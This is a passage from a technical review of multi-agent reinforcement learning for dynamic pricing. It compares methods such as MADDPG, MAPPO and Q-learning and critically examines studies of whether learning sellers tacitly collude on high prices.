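Non-stationarity also affects MADDPG through the actor, which must set its price before observing B's. Lowe and colleagues update the actor using rivals' actions from the replay buffer. Even if all nine one-period values were exact, training the actor on records from B's exploratory phase would still make a price of 1.70 appear about as good as 1.47.

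### Small steps and random prices

Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) uses a shared value function $V(s)$, which estimates future profit from the state without taking the sellers' prices as inputs. After each batch of experience, the program calculates the "advantage" $A$ of every action, which is how much better it turned out than $V(s)$ predicted. It then changes the policy to increase

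$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps the ratio between the two limits. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a program that charges 1.70 with probability 0.30 gains nothing in one update by raising that probability above 0.36.

Clipping slows the changes that each seller causes in its rivals' environments. MAPPO also avoids outdated records by learning from fresh experience. But a probability that grows by 20% per update can still rise from 1% to nearly 100% in about 25 updates. The correct value of $V(s)$ also changes as the sellers learn, because it depends on every seller's policy.

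Multi-agent soft actor-critic (MASAC) combines joint critics with a bonus for randomness in each seller's policy. The bonus keeps each seller exploring, but the resulting random prices add noise to its rivals' profits.

### Assuming that rivals play an equilibrium

Equilibrium learning deals with rivals' future policies by making an assumption about them. Liu (2022), in *Approximate Nash Equilibrium Learning for n-Player Markov Games in Dynamic Pricing*, combined neural networks with an older method, Nash Q-learning, whose update is

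$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma\,\mathcal N(s')\,]$$

$\mathcal N(s')$ is what a seller would earn from the next state on if everyone played a Nash equilibrium. In the three-price market, playing the competitive price forever is worth $20\times0.222=4.44$. Charging 1.70 against 1.93 is then worth $0.412+0.95\times4.44=4.63$, whatever B's current policy is. The target no longer changes as B learns, but it is wrong if B does not play that equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the sellers also have to choose the same one.

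Equilibria are hard to compute, so Liu's program approximates them. One network predicts how much a seller could gain by deviating from a given set of policies, and a search procedure looks for the policies that minimize this gain. A second network learns which policies the search found for each state.

Liu tested the method with identical firms that observe everything, have unlimited stock and choose among ten prices. Demand depends on current prices and a reference price based on the previous period's average price. Average profits mostly settled within the range that theory predicts for near-equilibrium prices. Q-learners that simply maximised their rewards generally earned less, which Liu attributes to excessive competition. Profits within the predicted range are weaker evidence than a best-response test, because different prices can produce the same profit. The method also relies on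 identical firms, since they all share one network.

### The 2026 retail benchmark

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (Santha Kumari Amma, 2026) compares independent DDPG, MADDPG, MAPPO and MASAC in a simulated market with three sellers. The simulation uses about 19,000 sales records for 50 popular products from the public UCI Online Retail dataset. A statistical model fitted to these records predicts monthly demand from prices, and the simulation adds random noise to the predictions.

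Each episode covers 24 monthly decisions. A seller can charge up to 30% more or less than a reference price, and a formula similar to the logit model divides demand among the three sellers. Sellers observe their stock but do not order any, and Santha Kumari Amma leaves inventory limits to future work. Each method trained for 400 episodes with each of ten random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the random events.

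| Method | Mean profit | Standard deviation across seeds | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| MADDPG | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Independent DDPG | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| MASAC | −0.007 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The study gives no unit for profit. Jain's index measures how evenly the sellers share it:

$$J=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i r_i\bigr)^2}{N\sum_i r_i^2}$$

The index is 1 if all sellers earn the same, and $1/N$ if one seller earns everything.

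The differences between seeds are too large to support the ranking in Santha Kumari Amma's study, which concludes that MAPPO is the most profitable method and is stable enough for real retail use. MAPPO earned 0.12 more than MADDPG and 0.29 more than independent DDPG, but with ten seeds the standard errors of those differences are about 0.32 and 0.42. A seed-by-seed comparison might be more precise, but the study doesn't include one.

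The evidence on stability is also weak. MAPPO's profits varied slightly more across seeds than MADDPG's. MASAC's profits varied by far the least because it failed in almost the same way with every seed.

### Costs that rise with the price

The study sets unit cost at 70% of the selling price, so profit is always 30% of revenue and the sellers are effectively maximising revenue. A price cut therefore needs a smaller increase in sales to maintain profit than it would in a shop with a fixed purchase cost per unit. Suppose a seller cuts its price from 10 to 9. If the product always costs 7, the margin falls from 3 to 2, and the seller needs 50% more sales to earn the same profit. If the cost is 70% of the price, the margin falls only to 2.70, and the seller needs 11% more sales.

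The cost rule is also hard to reconcile with MASAC's results. MASAC's Jain's index is 0.17, and with three sellers the index can fall below 1/3 only if some make a profit and others a loss. But a seller that keeps 30% of its revenue cannot lose money unless its sales are negative. The demand noise may have produced negative sales, or the program may have calculated costs differently from the published description.

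Santha Kumari Amma suggests that MASAC overestimated the value of some prices and explored too aggressively. She proposes twin critics as a possible fix, but the version described in the study already has two critics per seller. Soft actor-critic also does not generally fail at pricing. According to *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Frick's soft actor-critic sellers reached supracompetitive outcomes after much less training than Q-learning usually needs. The failure in the retail benchmark is therefore weak evidence against the method.

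### Why higher joint profit does not show better competition

The study gives two objectives. The first is each seller's own discounted profit, and the second, called the global objective, is the average of all three sellers' profits. The text does not make clear which one MAPPO's shared value function learned to predict.

The choice matters a great deal. If each seller in the three-price market received the average of both sellers' profits, its reward would be:

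| A's price | B charges 1.47 | B charges 1.70 | B charges 1.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 0.222 | 0.247 | 0.242 |
| 1.70 | 0.247 | 0.304 | 0.315 |
| 1.93 | 0.242 | 0.315 | 0.337 |

With its own profit as the reward, A would gain by cutting its price from 1.93 to 1.70 while B stayed at 1.93. With the average profit as the reward, the same cut lowers A's reward from 0.337 to 0.315, because the reward now includes B's loss. A's best price is then 1.70 if B charges 1.47, and 1.93 if B charges 1.70 or 1.93. Best replies therefore lead up to the monopoly price, whereas with separate rewards they lead down to the competitive price.

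Sellers trained on this average would not need threats or punishments to keep prices high, because the designer would have given them a cartel's objective. Better learning would bring their prices closer to a cartel's.

Each seller may have been trained on its own profit, with the average used only to summarize the results. Even then, higher joint profit would not show that the sellers competed better. It could come from tacit collusion, closer tracking of seasonal demand or fewer pricing mistakes. Joint profit could even rise as prices fell, if the sellers had been charging more than the monopoly price.

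The competitive and monopoly profits would help to separate these explanations, but the study reports neither, so readers cannot calculate a profit gain. MAPPO's sellers earned 47% more than the independent DDPG sellers. In the standard test market, moving from competition to full monopoly raises profit by 51%. The markets differ too much for a direct comparison, but a 47% difference is large enough to hide a change from competition to near-monopoly.

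Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues found that DDPG sellers earned more than MADDPG sellers in the version of their electricity market where companies choose both price and quantity. They interpret the extra profit as a learning failure that would lead a market designer to overestimate how well companies can exploit the rules. This is an inference, because they reported profits but not the optimality deficit for this version.

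The fairness scores do not measure competition either, because they measure only how profit is divided among the sellers. Two sellers in the three-price market who both charge the monopoly price get a perfect score of 1. If one undercuts the other by charging 1.70, the score falls to 0.91, although customers are better off.

The study also lists direct measures of competition, including how often sellers undercut each other and how closely their prices move together, but gives no figures for them. It reports only that prices and market shares changed moderately under MAPPO and MADDPG, and describes this as healthy competition "without excessive undercutting". Limited undercutting is not enough to show healthy competition, because sellers in a cartel would also rarely undercut each other.

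### When shared rewards make sense

Rewarding several agents with their combined profit is reasonable if they all belong to one firm. *Graph-Attentive MAPPO for Dynamic Retail Pricing* (Santha Kumari Amma, 2025) had already used MAPPO in this way. One retailer sells 60 products, a separate agent sets the price of each, and every agent receives the retailer's total profit as its reward. If a discount on one mug takes sales from another, the retailer wants the discounted mug's agent to account for that loss.

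*Decentralized Multi-product Pricing* (2026) studies a firm in which each product's price maximises only that product's revenue. This approach generally leaves out the effects on other products, so the resulting prices can differ from those that would be best for the firm. Two competing shops affect each other's sales in the same way, but competition between them depends on each shop ignoring the other's losses.

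MAPPO's reputation also comes largely from tasks in which agents work as a team. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better than MADDPG. A higher total reward is the goal of a cooperative task, but in a market it may mean that customers paid more.

### Simulations with known competitive prices

Other studies use simpler markets in which researchers can calculate the competitive and monopoly outcomes. In *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, Murthy and Pandey (2026) trained two independent DDPG sellers in a market with a competitive price of about 0.473 and a monopoly price of about 0.925. When both sellers changed their prices at the same time, they charged 0.785 on average, 69% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Independent DDPG sellers can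 therefore charge high prices without a joint critic or a shared reward.

In another version, each seller changed its price at random times, independently of the other. This reduced the figure to 36%. Adding a delay before each seller could see the other's price reduced it further, to 28%. Murthy and Pandey attribute the high prices to learned punishments, but they did not force a price cut to test this.

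In their study, when sellers changed prices five times as often, prices in three of the five runs were only about 35% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In the other two, the critics became unstable and prices rose far above the monopoly level. Those two runs raised the overall average to slightly above the monopoly level, which could be mistaken for nearly perfect collusion.

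Zai and Berry (2026), in *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum*, used independent deep Q-learning in markets for wireless service. In a basic two-seller version, the sellers settled on a price of about 0.24, between the competitive price of 0 and the monopoly price of 0.50. When sellers chose quantities instead, they settled at about 0.33 each, which is almost exactly the Nash quantity of 0.333 and above the collusive quantity of 0.25. Whether sellers chose prices or quantities therefore made a large difference to the outcome, even with the same learning method.

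Zai and Berry also found a case where moderately high prices slightly increased total welfare. The companies there shared a radio band, and higher prices reduced congestion on it. They could recognise this exception because they had known benchmarks, and didn't have to assume that every high price was harmful or every profitable method good.

*Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated its experiments with 50 seeds and found that some pairs of sellers settled near the competitive price, some between the competitive and monopoly prices, and some at two different stable prices with unequal profits. How far prices rose depended on the market model, and all the algorithms colluded least under logit demand. A ranking of algorithms from one simulated market may therefore not hold in another.

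Having three sellers in a market does not guarantee competition. In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), groups of three and five deep-learning sellers settled at prices that averaged above the monopoly price. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports that prices fell as the number of sellers grew, but that some bandit algorithms kept prices above the competitive level even with ten sellers.

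### The 2025 supply-chain benchmark

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains* (Hazenberg, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares learning sellers with sellers that follow fixed rules. Four sellers offer the same five products and change their prices every week for two simulated years. A model fitted to records from a British online gift retailer predicts demand. The simulation has no supply limits or delivery delays, despite the paper's title, and stock levels do not affect prices.

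The study tested MADDPG and two methods based on deep Q-learning. In one, which it calls MADQN, the sellers learn independently. The other, QMIX, combines several separate value estimates into one joint estimate, so that a higher separate estimate never lowers the joint one. The study's text describes QMIX as combining the estimates of different agents, while its diagram shows it combining estimates for the products of a single agent. It is therefore unclear whether QMIX coordinated competing sellers or only each seller's own products. The rule-based sellers used five strategies:

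- adding a fixed markup to cost;
- matching competitors' average price with a small discount;
- staying close to past prices;
- following recent changes in demand;
- charging more in busy seasons.

| Sellers | Mean return per seller | Jain's index | Price volatility | Volatility of market shares (percentage points) | "Nash proximity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rule-based | £22,817 | 0.99 | 0.024 | 0.0 | 0.85 |
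| Four MADDPG | £89,861 | 0.88 | 0.052 | 9.5 | 0.86 |
| Four QMIX | £393,121 | 0.70 | 0.075 | 17.5 | 0.81 |
| Four MADQN | £997,669 | 0.58 | 0.085 | 22.4 | 0.58 |
| One MADDPG, three rule-based | £75,734 | 0.99 | 0.050 | 1.1 | 1.00 |

Hazenberg and colleagues report that learning sellers earned more than rule-based ones, but their prices were less stable and they shared revenue less equally. This trade-off was most extreme for the independent MADQN sellers, which earned about 44 times as much as the rule-based sellers.

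The demand model explains much of this gap. Its price elasticity is −0.072, so a 10% price increase reduces sales by only about 0.7% and raises revenue by about 9%. Hazenberg and colleagues acknowledge that MADQN and QMIX exploited this by raising prices. To produce the whole gain through higher prices alone, at constant elasticity, MADQN would have needed prices almost 60 times those of the rule-based sellers. Hazenberg and colleagues tested the demand response only at prices between half and two and a half times their original level.

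Random exploration may also have contributed. MADQN and QMIX start by choosing every price change at random, and under the published settings the random share falls by 0.5% per episode. After the 30 training episodes, these sellers would still have chosen at random 86% of the time. The reported returns are averages over all episodes, so they include this behaviour. Unless the program reduced exploration faster than these settings specify, the table compares mostly random price changes with MADDPG's smaller adjustments.

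The measure called "Nash proximity" does not test for an equilibrium. It is

$$1-\min(1,\;10\times\text{average relative price change})$$

A seller that changes its price by 1% a week scores 0.9, and one that never changes it scores 1. A cartel with fixed prices would also score 1, even if each member could earn more by undercutting the others. The optimality deficit would show that gain.

Hazenberg and colleagues define price convergence as 1 minus the ratio of the standard deviation of prices to the highest price. The standard deviation of positive prices can hardly exceed half of the highest price, so the result should never be much below 0.5. But they report 0.01 for MADQN, so they must have calculated something else.

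The study found no statistically significant difference in returns between learning and rule-based sellers. However, its test compared only four pairs of sellers. The smallest possible two-sided p-value with four pairs is 0.125, which is the value obtained, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the difference was. Comparing the eight independent runs would have been more informative.

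In the mixed markets, one learner may have raised its rivals' returns. With one MADQN seller and three rule-based sellers, the mean return was £945,045 and Jain's index was 0.999. If both figures describe the same revenues, the rule-based sellers earned almost as much as the learner, and about 40 times what they earned in markets with only rule-based sellers. Sellers that match competitors' prices may have followed the learner's prices upwards, but the study does not report the prices that would confirm this.

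### Could competing firms train together?

Santha Kumari Amma recommends MAPPO for real retail markets, but centralised training requires information that competitors normally keep private. A shop can often see its rivals' prices but usually not their stock, sales or costs, which the benchmark's central value function uses. MADDPG also needs the rivals' policies to calculate its training target.

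Lowe and colleagues do not consider it very restrictive to assume access to other agents' policies, because a researcher who trains all the agents in a simulation often has it. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) makes the same assumption, but only for cooperative tasks. Rival shops could pool their data or hire the same company to train their programs, although sharing data may itself break competition law.

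A firm could instead estimate its rivals' policies. Lowe and colleagues describe a version of MADDPG in which each agent trains an extra network to predict another agent's actions. But that network takes the other agent's observations as inputs, and a shop may see only its rival's price. If the rival cuts its price because its warehouse is full, the shop may mistake the cut for retaliation.

A firm could also build a simulated market, train all the sellers in it and then use only its own actor. That would be legal and technically simple, but the policy might work well only against the simulated rivals. Lowe and colleagues warn that agents in competitive settings can overfit to their opponents and fail when those opponents change. They recommend training several policies for each agent and choosing one at random in every episode, so that the other agents must cope with all of them. *Dealing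 with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions another variant of MADDPG, which trains its critic with a worst-case method to be more robust when opponents change. Both methods can prepare a seller for a wider range of rivals, but real rivals may still behave in ways that no simulated seller did.

If the firm's program keeps learning after it enters the real market, it no longer has the rivals' private information. It must then rely on estimates of their policies or return to independent learning. Centralised training may still have given it a better starting policy.

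A shared simulator could also help firms to coordinate. If several shops bought policies that one supplier had trained to maximise average profit, they could charge high prices without exchanging any data after the purchase. Friedrich and colleagues warn that methods that deliberately influence how other agents learn could lead to stronger collusion or exploit other firms in the market.

A regulator or market operator that wants to test new rules can more easily justify centralised training, since it can train every simulated firm itself. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues simulated electricity companies that use MADDPG to learn how much to produce, and added an agent that sets a price cap. As they increased the weight on consumers' interests, the market price fell towards the cost of production, in line with theory. The results varied considerably between settings, and they caution that this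 simple version may not be suitable for designing real markets.

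## Q-learning sellers that arrive at high prices

Competing firms cannot normally train their programs together, so each program usually learns alone. In the best-known experiment with such independent learners, published by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, two tabular Q-learners compete in the standard test market and end up charging far more than the competitive price. Other researchers have reproduced the high prices many times but disagree about the cause. The programs may have learned to punish undercutting, or they may have stopped experimenting before they discovered that undercutting is profitable.

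### The 2020 experiment

Each seller uses the standard list of 15 prices and remembers one period, so it has 225 states. In period $t$ it explores with probability

$$\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}$$

In the main experiment, $\beta=4\times10^{-6}$, so a seller still chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions. A session ended once both sellers had kept the same preferred price in every one of the 225 states for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions met this test for convergence, although no theorem guaranteed that they would. Learning was slow because neither program can settle on its prices while the other is still trying random ones. With a middling amount of exploration, sessions lasted 850,000 periods on average, or 97 years if prices change once an hour.

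Once the sellers' policies had settled, each seller charged a constant price in 64% of sessions, though the two sellers' prices differed in more than half of these. Prices followed a two-period cycle in another 24% of sessions and a longer cycle in the remaining 12%.

The average profit gain was 85%. It stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. Changes to the market or to the sellers' patience had larger effects:

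| Version of the experiment | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Main experiment | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Large random shifts in demand | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One of the sellers enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 16% |

With such a coarse price list, a score of 16% is close to competitive, and sellers without memory also scored low. The theory of collusion predicts both results, because later losses do not deter a seller that gives them little weight, and a seller cannot punish a price cut it does not remember.

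### What happens after a forced price cut

To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller, after training, to cut its price for a single period, choosing the cut that would earn it the most in that period. Both sellers then followed their learned policies again.

Suppose both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78 and one then cut its price. In the next period, the rival lowers its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the cut was large or small. The seller that made the cut also charges a low price, on average just above its rival's. In most cases, both prices climb back to their old level after five to seven periods. The cut reduces the first seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and is unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

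Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment. They note that after a small cut, both sellers go on to charge even less than the forced price, which would be unlikely if prices were only drifting back to their resting point. They also find that profit gains are higher in settings where the rival cuts its price more, with a correlation of 0.76.

They then compared each seller's final policy with the best response to its rival. In about half the sessions, both sellers were playing best responses at the prices they actually charged, and the average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2%. They concluded that even a very clever opponent could gain little by exploiting the programs. The policies were rarely best responses in every state, including those the sellers no longer visited, and much of the later dispute is about these unvisited states.

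### Prices that nobody tests any more

Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that buy and sell a storable good, and applied them to battery operation. The programs learned only from past market prices and their own profits, and quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that such outcomes can come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy.

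In the three-price market, seller A once tried 1.93 against a rival at 1.47, earned only 0.115 and went back to 1.47. Suppose that both sellers are memoryless, have stopped exploring and have the same entries A had then, so they both move to 1.93 in the same period. Each earns 0.337, and its entry for 1.93 rises from 0.224 to 0.235. Both sellers therefore stay at 1.93, and the entry keeps rising towards 0.337. Either seller could earn 0.412 by charging 1.70, but its entry for 1.70 is still about 0.22, so it never tries 1.70 again and the price stays high without any threat. Banchio and Mantegazza, whose model Lopes de Moraes and De Losso discuss, named this kind of mechanism "spontaneous coupling".

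Exploration also affects the prices that deep Q-learning sellers reach. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (Zai and Berry, 2026) has two such sellers compete for customers on a shared resource. In one example, the sellers learned to charge 0.15, the higher of the market's two Nash equilibrium prices. With less exploration, both settled at about 0.35. This is a single comparison, but it fits the argument that sellers keep high prices when they stop exploring too early.

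The 2020 results do not fit the simplest version of that argument. Profit gains tended to be highest when exploration lasted long and the learning rate was low, although taking either too far reduced them. But the timing of the random trials matters as well as their number. Under the 2020 schedule, half of one seller's random trials happen while the other seller is also choosing at random, no matter how slowly exploration fades. Many of the rest happen while the other seller's policy is still changing. A seller can therefore try every price many times and still have little evidence of what a price cut would earn against its rival's final policy.

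In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accept that programs sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible by design or cannot be an equilibrium. They call this spurious collusion and examine how the rate and mode of exploration produce it. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Calvano and colleagues still classify the 2020 outcomes as genuine collusion because of the response to forced price cuts and the effect of the discount factor.

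### Which price cuts the policies deter

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 new pairs of Q-learners in the same market for two million periods each, then switched off learning and exploration and examined the frozen policies. When one seller was forced to cut its price, the response was the same as in 2020. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices later recovered in 1,006.

They also forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival again cut its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51, in 960 pairs, and prices recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found that price rises trigger price wars in this market. A rule that punishes every departure from the usual price could produce this response, but punishing a price rise would be a strange way to protect a cartel, because the higher price had sent customers to the rival.

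The recovery also has a simpler explanation. With one period of memory and no exploration, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. In 89% of the trained pairs of sellers, all 225 starting points eventually led to the same prices or the same cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Even policies from tables of random numbers returned to their old prices 70% of the time, although they took 14 periods on average, compared with 5 for the trained sellers. The recovery is therefore weak evidence of punishment. Punishment is still possible, because sellers that punished a price cut and then resumed their old prices would also return to those prices from every starting point.

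A more decisive test is whether undercutting pays. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm that the one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But a seller that undercuts its rival does not have to return to its old policy a period later. In the three-price market, suppose B charges 1.93 until A undercuts it, then charges 1.70 for one period, and then returns to 1.93 whatever A does. Over two periods, A earns:

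| A's plan | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 1.93 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.674 |
| Charge 1.70, then return to 1.93 | 0.412 | 0.218 | 0.630 |
| Charge 1.70, then 1.47 | 0.412 | 0.310 | 0.722 |

B's behaviour looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, and it makes a one-period price cut unprofitable for A. But A can earn 7% more by alternating between 1.70 and 1.47 forever than by staying at 1.93.

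Lopes de Moraes and De Losso searched for the best plan of any length against each frozen policy using dynamic programming, which finds the exact best response when the rival's rule is known. On average, the best plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5%. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2020 conclusion that little can be gained by exploiting the programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference mainly to the test. As they read it, the earlier calculation considered one deviation from the learned policy at a time, starting from prices in use, whereas theirs lets a seller keep deviating. Training also made some difference. In five pairs that they trained until the policies were stable, as in 2020, the average gain from the best plan was 10.4%.

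A real firm could not do this calculation without knowing its rival's whole policy, but a learning program can find a profitable plan by trial and error. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-learners against each other, froze their policies and matched them with untrained deep-learning rivals. After 100,000 periods, the newcomers charged about 1.60, while the frozen sellers still charged about 1.80 against deep Q-learning and 1.75 against PPO. The newcomers' profit gains were mostly above 1, meaning they earned more than a cartel member would, while the frozen sellers' gains were around 0. The frozen policies therefore did not reliably punish undercutting.

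Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither seller tries the deviations that would be profitable. As exploration fades, the sellers visit fewer states, and the Q-table entries for all other states keep their starting values or reflect only a few trials. Their tests support the findings that prices are high and that a one-period cut is usually unprofitable, but contradict the broader claim that punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. The tests don't explain why memory and patience mattered so much in 2020, because they used the same memory and discount factor for all pairs of sellers.

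### New partners for trained sellers

If a seller had learned a collusive strategy of its own, it should be able to use that strategy with a new partner. To test this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso formed 2,000 random pairs of frozen sellers from different training runs and measured the resulting prices from all 225 starting points. Their index, which measures prices instead of profits, averaged 0.669 for the original pairs and 0.134 for the new ones, which they describe as an 80% collapse in coordination.

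The 80% is the relative fall in this index while learning is switched off, not the share of pairs that stopped colluding. The average price fell by only 14%, from about 1.78 to 1.53. If both sellers charged these averages, their profit gain would drop by roughly three quarters, from about 0.86 to 0.22.

Each policy was suited to the environment that one rival had created, and a new rival led it into states where it had learned very little. The index was still only 0.138 when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so different price levels were not the main obstacle.

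Calvano and colleagues had already paired sellers with new partners, with exploration off but learning still on. The profit gain at first fell from 85% to about 20%, much as in the frozen test. The sellers then adapted to each other, and their profits mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. A change of partner may therefore disrupt high prices only temporarily if the sellers keep learning.

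### Tabular and deep learners

Deng and colleagues also let identical programs learn against each other, using the standard logit market and two markets in which customers buy from the cheaper seller. Every seller had 15 possible prices. The tabular Q-learners trained for a million periods and the deep learners for 100,000, with 20 runs of each. These are the approximate average profit gains:

| Market | Tabular Q-learning | Deep Q-learning | PPO |
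|---|---|---|---|
| Logit demand | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cheaper seller serves everyone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cheaper seller has limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

The proposed explanation is that a tabular Q-learner updates its Q-table immediately after each period, so two sellers that happen to reach high prices together can quickly reinforce them. In deep Q-learning, the replay buffer would break up such sequences, and PPO's small steps would keep it from locking in high prices quickly. The differences in the table are large, but the experiments did not vary these features one at a time, so they do not show that these features caused the differences.

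Deep learning does not reliably produce competitive prices either. Frick reports that PPO sellers in the logit market reached profit gains above 80% within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever their rival did. This left them open to undercutting. Frick's sellers choose from a continuous range of prices, while Deng and colleagues' sellers choose from a list, and other training settings may differ too. The choice of algorithm alone therefore does not determine how far prices rise.

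Frick's main experiments use soft actor-critic programs that maximise average profit per period. They estimate the value of charging price $a$ in state $s$ as

$$q(s,a)=\mathbb E\left[\,r-\bar r+v(s')\,\right]$$

where $r$ is the current profit, $\bar r$ is the long-run average profit and $v(s')$ is the value of the next state. (The full formula also includes soft actor-critic's usual bonus for randomness.) Each period counts by how much its profit exceeds the average, and a later loss counts as much as an immediate one. If both sellers in the three-price market normally charge 1.93, a cut to 1.70 brings in 0.075 more than the average. One period with both sellers at 1.47 then costs 0.115, which is enough to make the cut unprofitable.

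These programs also learn faster, because each update changes their estimates for many prices at once. Frick trained 100 pairs for 50,000 periods, which is less than six years of hourly price changes. A forced one-period cut was unprofitable in 36% of the tests, and Frick describes the policies in these cases as mutual best responses. When a cut was profitable, the gain was typically hundredths of a percent. In a run that Frick presents as representative, prices recovered after small cuts, but large cuts led both sellers to settle near the competitive price. This looks more like punishment than the tabular sellers' responses, which were much the same for cuts of any size.

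The 36% does not measure how often the programs colluded. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level, 41% of cuts were unprofitable, because undercutting gains a seller little when prices are that low. At the end of training, the average profit gain was about 30%, below the 40% benchmark for uniform pricing. Pairs that passed the test tended to earn more, but the correlation was only 0.20.

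Frick mainly tested one-period price cuts, the same test that most of the tabular sellers passed in the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. When Frick repeated the cut for five periods, 83% of the unprofitable cuts remained unprofitable. This is stronger evidence than a single cut, but it does not cover plans in which a seller adjusts its price as its rival responds. The experiments show that modern programs can learn to pass the standard test faster, at least in some runs. Searching for the best plan against each frozen policy would show whether the learned policies are true best responses.

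### Sellers that change prices at different times

In all of these experiments, both sellers set new prices at the same time. Real shops may change prices at different times, for instance when their own stock runs low. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let each Q-learner update at random times. Whenever one seller updates, the other also updates with probability $q$, so they always move together at $q=1$ and move independently at $q=0$.

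Sellers without memory colluded only when their updates were well synchronised. In the earlier example of two memoryless sellers, if A raises its price to 1.93 while B stays at 1.47, A earns 0.115 and soon goes back. Both sellers have to raise their prices at about the same time to find the high price profitable. In a demonstration with two prices, Conjeaud and colleagues let the sellers update together 100,000 times and then switched them to independent timing. Before the switch, the sellers alternated between phases of high and low prices. Afterwards, they failed to return to high prices together and charged the low price most of the time.

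Conjeaud and colleagues also tested two kinds of Q-learners with memory. One observed the average price its rival had charged since its own last update, and the other observed its rival's current price. Both kinds colluded more when their updates were more synchronised. Sellers that observed average prices earned barely more under independent timing than sellers that priced at random, but those that observed current prices earned very high profits even when they never moved together. Timing seems to matter beyond tabular Q-learning too, because the prices of Murthy and Pandey's deep learners also fell when the sellers moved at random times.

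Conjeaud and colleagues tested for punishment by comparing how prices moved after forced price cuts in trained and untrained pairs of sellers. Among trained sellers that observed current prices, prices fell and recovered in a distinct pattern at every level of synchronisation. The comparison shows that training created this pattern, but not that undercutting became unprofitable. The versions with memory had only ten runs for each value of $q$, so the study's broad contrasts are more reliable than small differences between neighbouring values.

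### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that sellers can reach high prices without making threats or failing to maximise their profits, although the debate about the 2020 experiment often assumes that one of the two is required. In the paper's model, one seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as it would have by charging the best single price throughout. If the other seller then chooses a pricing strategy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would, both sellers end up with a substantial share of monopoly revenue.

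Consider a simple version in which production costs nothing and every customer buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1. The competitive price is close to 0. Seller A uses a no-regret algorithm, while B draws its price at random from a fixed distribution and never reacts to A. For any price $p$ from 0.37 up to just below 1, B's price is higher than $p$ with probability $0.37/p$. A therefore earns

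$$p\times\frac{0.37}{p}=0.37$$

at every price in that range. With a slight adjustment to the distribution, B can make a price just below 1 the best choice for A. A then sells only when B charges exactly 1, which happens 37% of the time, and earns about 0.37. B serves the customers the rest of the time at lower prices and also earns about 0.37. Customers pay 0.74 on average.

A has learned correctly in this example. B's pricing never changes, so A's environment is stationary, and A finds the best price for it. B makes no threats, because its prices do not depend on what A does. B also has little reason to compete harder, since A would learn to lower its own price in response. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that such a pair of algorithms can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by switching to a different algorithm. The result requires A's algorithm to meet a stricter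 standard called no swap regret. A seller meets it if, in the long run, it could not have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepts the mathematics but objects to the word "collusion". A does what any good pricing program should do when demand is fixed, and Hartline argues that an outcome counts as collusion only if both sellers' choices are to blame. On this view, only B behaves non-competitively. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases. They cite earlier proofs that average prices become competitive if both sellers use algorithms with no swap regret. In their example, B's fixed distribution does not meet that standard, because B could earn more by charging just under A's price every time.

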